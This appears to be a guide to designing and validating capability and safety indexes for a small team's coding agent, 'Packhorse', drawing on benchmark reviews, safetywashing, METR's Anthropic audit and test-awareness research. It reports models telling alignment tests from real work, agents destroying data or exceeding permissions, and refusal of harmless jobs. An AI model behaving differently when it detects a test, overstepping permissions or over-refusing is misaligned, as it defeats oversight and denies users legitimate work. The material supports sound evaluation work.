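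Published benchmarks often lack statistical tests and evidence of validity. Of the 445 articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent gave evidence of validity. The second figure reflects a lenient standard, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance was a middling 0.52, but the 16 percent figure is low enough that this hardly matters. The review didn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and there is little reason to expect private scores to be better than published ones.

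### Tests a small team can run

To check the index's content, the team can show each task to three people who buy or manage this sort of work, without telling them how Packhorse did. The team asks whether a job like that would matter to them and drops any task that fewer than two say would. It then asks them what is missing from the index, which is more useful than asking about the tasks already in it.

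Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, carried out a much larger review of their index, which has 809 metrics for whether a model helps or harms the people who talk to it. Experts checked a sample of the metrics against their sources. The researchers measured whether the model judge gave the same verdicts when run again, and they tried other weightings of the parts. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.67, which is good support for the scoring step. But the conversations last six turns and a model plays the user, so it is still unknown whether the scores predict anything about real people's well-being.

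A second check is to compare the index with results from a different method. Packhorse's index uses automatic tests, so the team could have developers rank the work of four builds on 20 jobs without seeing the test results. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that the methods must differ because two tests can agree just by sharing a format. Desai and colleagues found that in a group of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether a benchmark used a model judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. If Packhorse's team has one model judge mark two sets of tasks, a close match between the results may mostly reflect the judge.

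The index also shouldn't change in response to things unrelated to the construct. To check this, the team can have a language model rewrite Packhorse's closing messages in clumsy prose and then score the same saved work again. The automatic test results won't change, but staff ratings might well fall, which would show that part of each rating was for style.

To test whether the index predicts how much work customers accept, the team can randomly give customers one of two builds. Suppose the index puts one build 6 points ahead, and each handles 500 jobs in a month. Customers accept 70 percent of the work from the lower-scoring build and 76 percent from the higher-scoring one. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about half a point to 11.5 points, so 1,000 jobs are barely enough to confirm a gain of this size. A team with 100 jobs a month can't test single updates this way,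 and should compare builds that are half a year apart.

The easiest way to test the index is to damage the agent deliberately and see whether its score drops. One colleague prepares three copies of a build that scores 60. The first is unchanged, the second can't run a project's tests before submitting its work, and the third throws away its result in a random tenth of jobs. Nobody else knows which is which. The third copy should score about 54. If its scores can't be distinguished from the original's after four runs each, the index won't detect an accidental regression of that size either. Passing shows only that the index responds to the kinds of damage the colleague thought of.

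### Safety scores that follow capability

Builders also need to check whether a safety score is measuring general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, do nothing specific about safety, and present the result as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing. The paper also warns that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

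A broader study by Desai and colleagues, covering 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks, partly confirms the result. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Some of the correlations with capability were negative, which is as much a sign that ability affects the score as a positive correlation would be.

BBQ is a test of social bias. A question might describe a man and a woman who go to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and companies often report it as their only bias result for new models.

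On refusal benchmarks, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test moved in opposite directions. An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on Packhorse's old safety prompts, so a safety index needs to include harmless requests as well.

The correlations don't show whether a safety benchmark is bad. Some safety depends on ability, since an agent can't avoid deleting backups if it doesn't recognize them. Newer models have also had more training of every kind, which would make capability and safety rise together even if neither affected the other. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, and that safety tests may agree only weakly because safety itself depends on the user and the situation.

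An agent builder can better test a safety score by changing the agent's safety and leaving its ability alone. For example, the team can delete the instruction to ask before destructive actions, which leaves the underlying model as capable as before. The safety score should then fall sharply, while the capability score should stay the same or rise a little because the agent stops less often. If the safety score doesn't change, it isn't measuring what the team needs, and its correlation with capability hardly matters.

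The safety tasks must also look like real work to the agent. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 project in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The Packhorse team can have the agent's underlying model sort 50 safety tasks and 50 ordinary ones. If it sorts more than about 60 of the 100 correctly, the safety tasks need rewriting.

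### Outside checks

In all these tests, the people who built the index also judge it, and they want it to be valid. When Anthropic proposed its three public measures of AI development in September 2026, it also announced a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would monitor such measures and report incidents.

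METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows some of what an outside review can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup covers only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

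Anthropic's capability index shows a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that doesn't account for the analysts' own choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under different analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Builders of small indexes should likewise recompute their trend under every choice they might reasonably have made.

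Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR had secured the right to say so, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR on the central point. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it expected. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

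A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The commercial reason is believable, since some of the details might help competitors move faster, but it doesn't explain why a government body couldn't see them in confidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion, even though the use of computing power is one of the three things Anthropic had offered to measure in public.

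The assessment was still useful. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration that was occurring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have learned from the company's own report.

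Open data allows a different kind of check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's index, which treats the human time for each task as exactly known. Accounting for the uncertainty in those times changed the doubling rate by less than 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend, but the data needed to test this weren't public. A single blogger did the reanalysis with code written mostly by AI, so such checks now take little work when the data are public.

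The Packhorse team can't hire METR, but it can give an outside developer the tasks, saved outputs and marking code, and ask them to recompute the latest score. It should agree in writing that the developer may tell customers what the team withheld.

### Two specifications for Packhorse

The old headline score had three parts: 200 tasks, a staff rating and safety. The team adds the old tasks to the pool of new candidates, but most of the old ones drop out because the weak pilot systems pass them too. The team leaves out the staff rating because it fails the damage test, averaging 7.2 for the unchanged copy and 7.1 for the copy that throws away a tenth of its work. Safety gets its own index. The only weighting left is that each range of task lengths counts equally.

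| | Capability index, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of the builds that pass the safety rules customers get |
| Construct | Share of customers' coding and data jobs, up to two days of a junior developer's time, that Packhorse finishes acceptably without help |
| Left out | Safety, longer jobs, choosing what to work on |
| Tasks | 200, with 50 in each of four ranges: under 1 hour, 1–4, 4–8 and 8–16 hours |
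| Marking | Automatic tests, and developers check 50 results a month by hand |
| Formula | Average pass rate over four runs, always shown with the four separate rates |
| Error | About 1 point for the same tasks, up to 3.5 points for other tasks of the same kind |
| Rule | Switch builds for a gain of at least 3 points that also appears on 100 fresh tasks |
| Validity checks | Damage test every quarter, random trial with customers twice a year |
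| Changes | New tasks or tests mean a new version number and reruns of three old builds |
| Retirement | Write harder tasks at 75 percent, stop at 90, or stop at once if customers' acceptance no longer follows the score |

A build that is truly 3 points better will reach the 3-point minimum only half the time. The team accepts this because missing a small gain does little harm.

| | Safety index, version 1 |
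|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a build may go to customers at all |
| Construct | How often Packhorse destroys data, leaks it or exceeds its permissions when a job gives it the chance |
| Left out | Customers who misuse it deliberately, and attacks the team hasn't thought of |
| Tasks | 300 risky jobs, 60 of each of five kinds, hidden in copies of real work, plus 100 harmless jobs that look risky |
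| Marking | A program compares files and permissions before and after, and a person reads every flagged case and 30 others |
| Formula | Number of failures by kind and severity, next to the number of harmless jobs refused |
| Error | No failures in 300 jobs means a rate below about 1 percent, and none in 60 means below about 5 percent |
| Rule | Any severe failure blocks the release, and so do more than five refusals of harmless jobs |
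| Validity checks | The score must get worse without the instruction to ask first, an agent that always refuses must fail, and the model must not be able to pick out the safety jobs |
| Changes | After a repair, test with new jobs of the same kind |
| Retirement | Replace jobs that the agent recognizes as tests, and add a kind after any real incident the index missed |

The second table has no rule for retiring the safety index when it reaches a perfect score, because the index is meant to stop bad releases. The rule against severe failures is strict, but it often misses builds that rarely fail. A build that fails severely in one risky job out of 100 has a 95 percent chance of being caught, while one that fails in one out of 1,000 has a 26 percent chance. Before it sees the result, the team has to decide whether the second build would be safe enough, which depends on how many risky jobs it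 will get.

### The cost, and when to do without

If it takes an hour to turn a real job into a task with working tests, the 300 candidates take 300 hours. Three reviewers who spend five minutes on each add 75 hours. The 400 safety jobs, at half an hour each, add 200 hours. The total is 575 hours, or nearly three weeks of work for the whole team of five. The pilot needs 6,000 runs, which cost $3,000 at 50 cents each. After that, each build costs $600 for 1,200 runs, and checking work by hand takes a day or two a month.

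Many small teams shouldn't build an index. With 50 tasks, a pass rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so an index would mostly measure noise. An index also isn't worth building if nobody can name a decision that depends on it, or if its parts are so different that people would ask for the separate numbers anyway. After comparing the public evidence on ten large models, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend reporting capability, robust behavior and openness about governance separately instead of combining them into a safety score.

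Such a team can keep one page that lists 30 named tasks, each marked pass or fail for the last few builds. Below the tasks, the team can list every harmful action from the past month, with a sentence on what happened. It can still run the damage test, which takes an afternoon. If an investor insists on a single number, the team can give the share of last month's jobs that customers accepted, along with how many of those jobs were easy.
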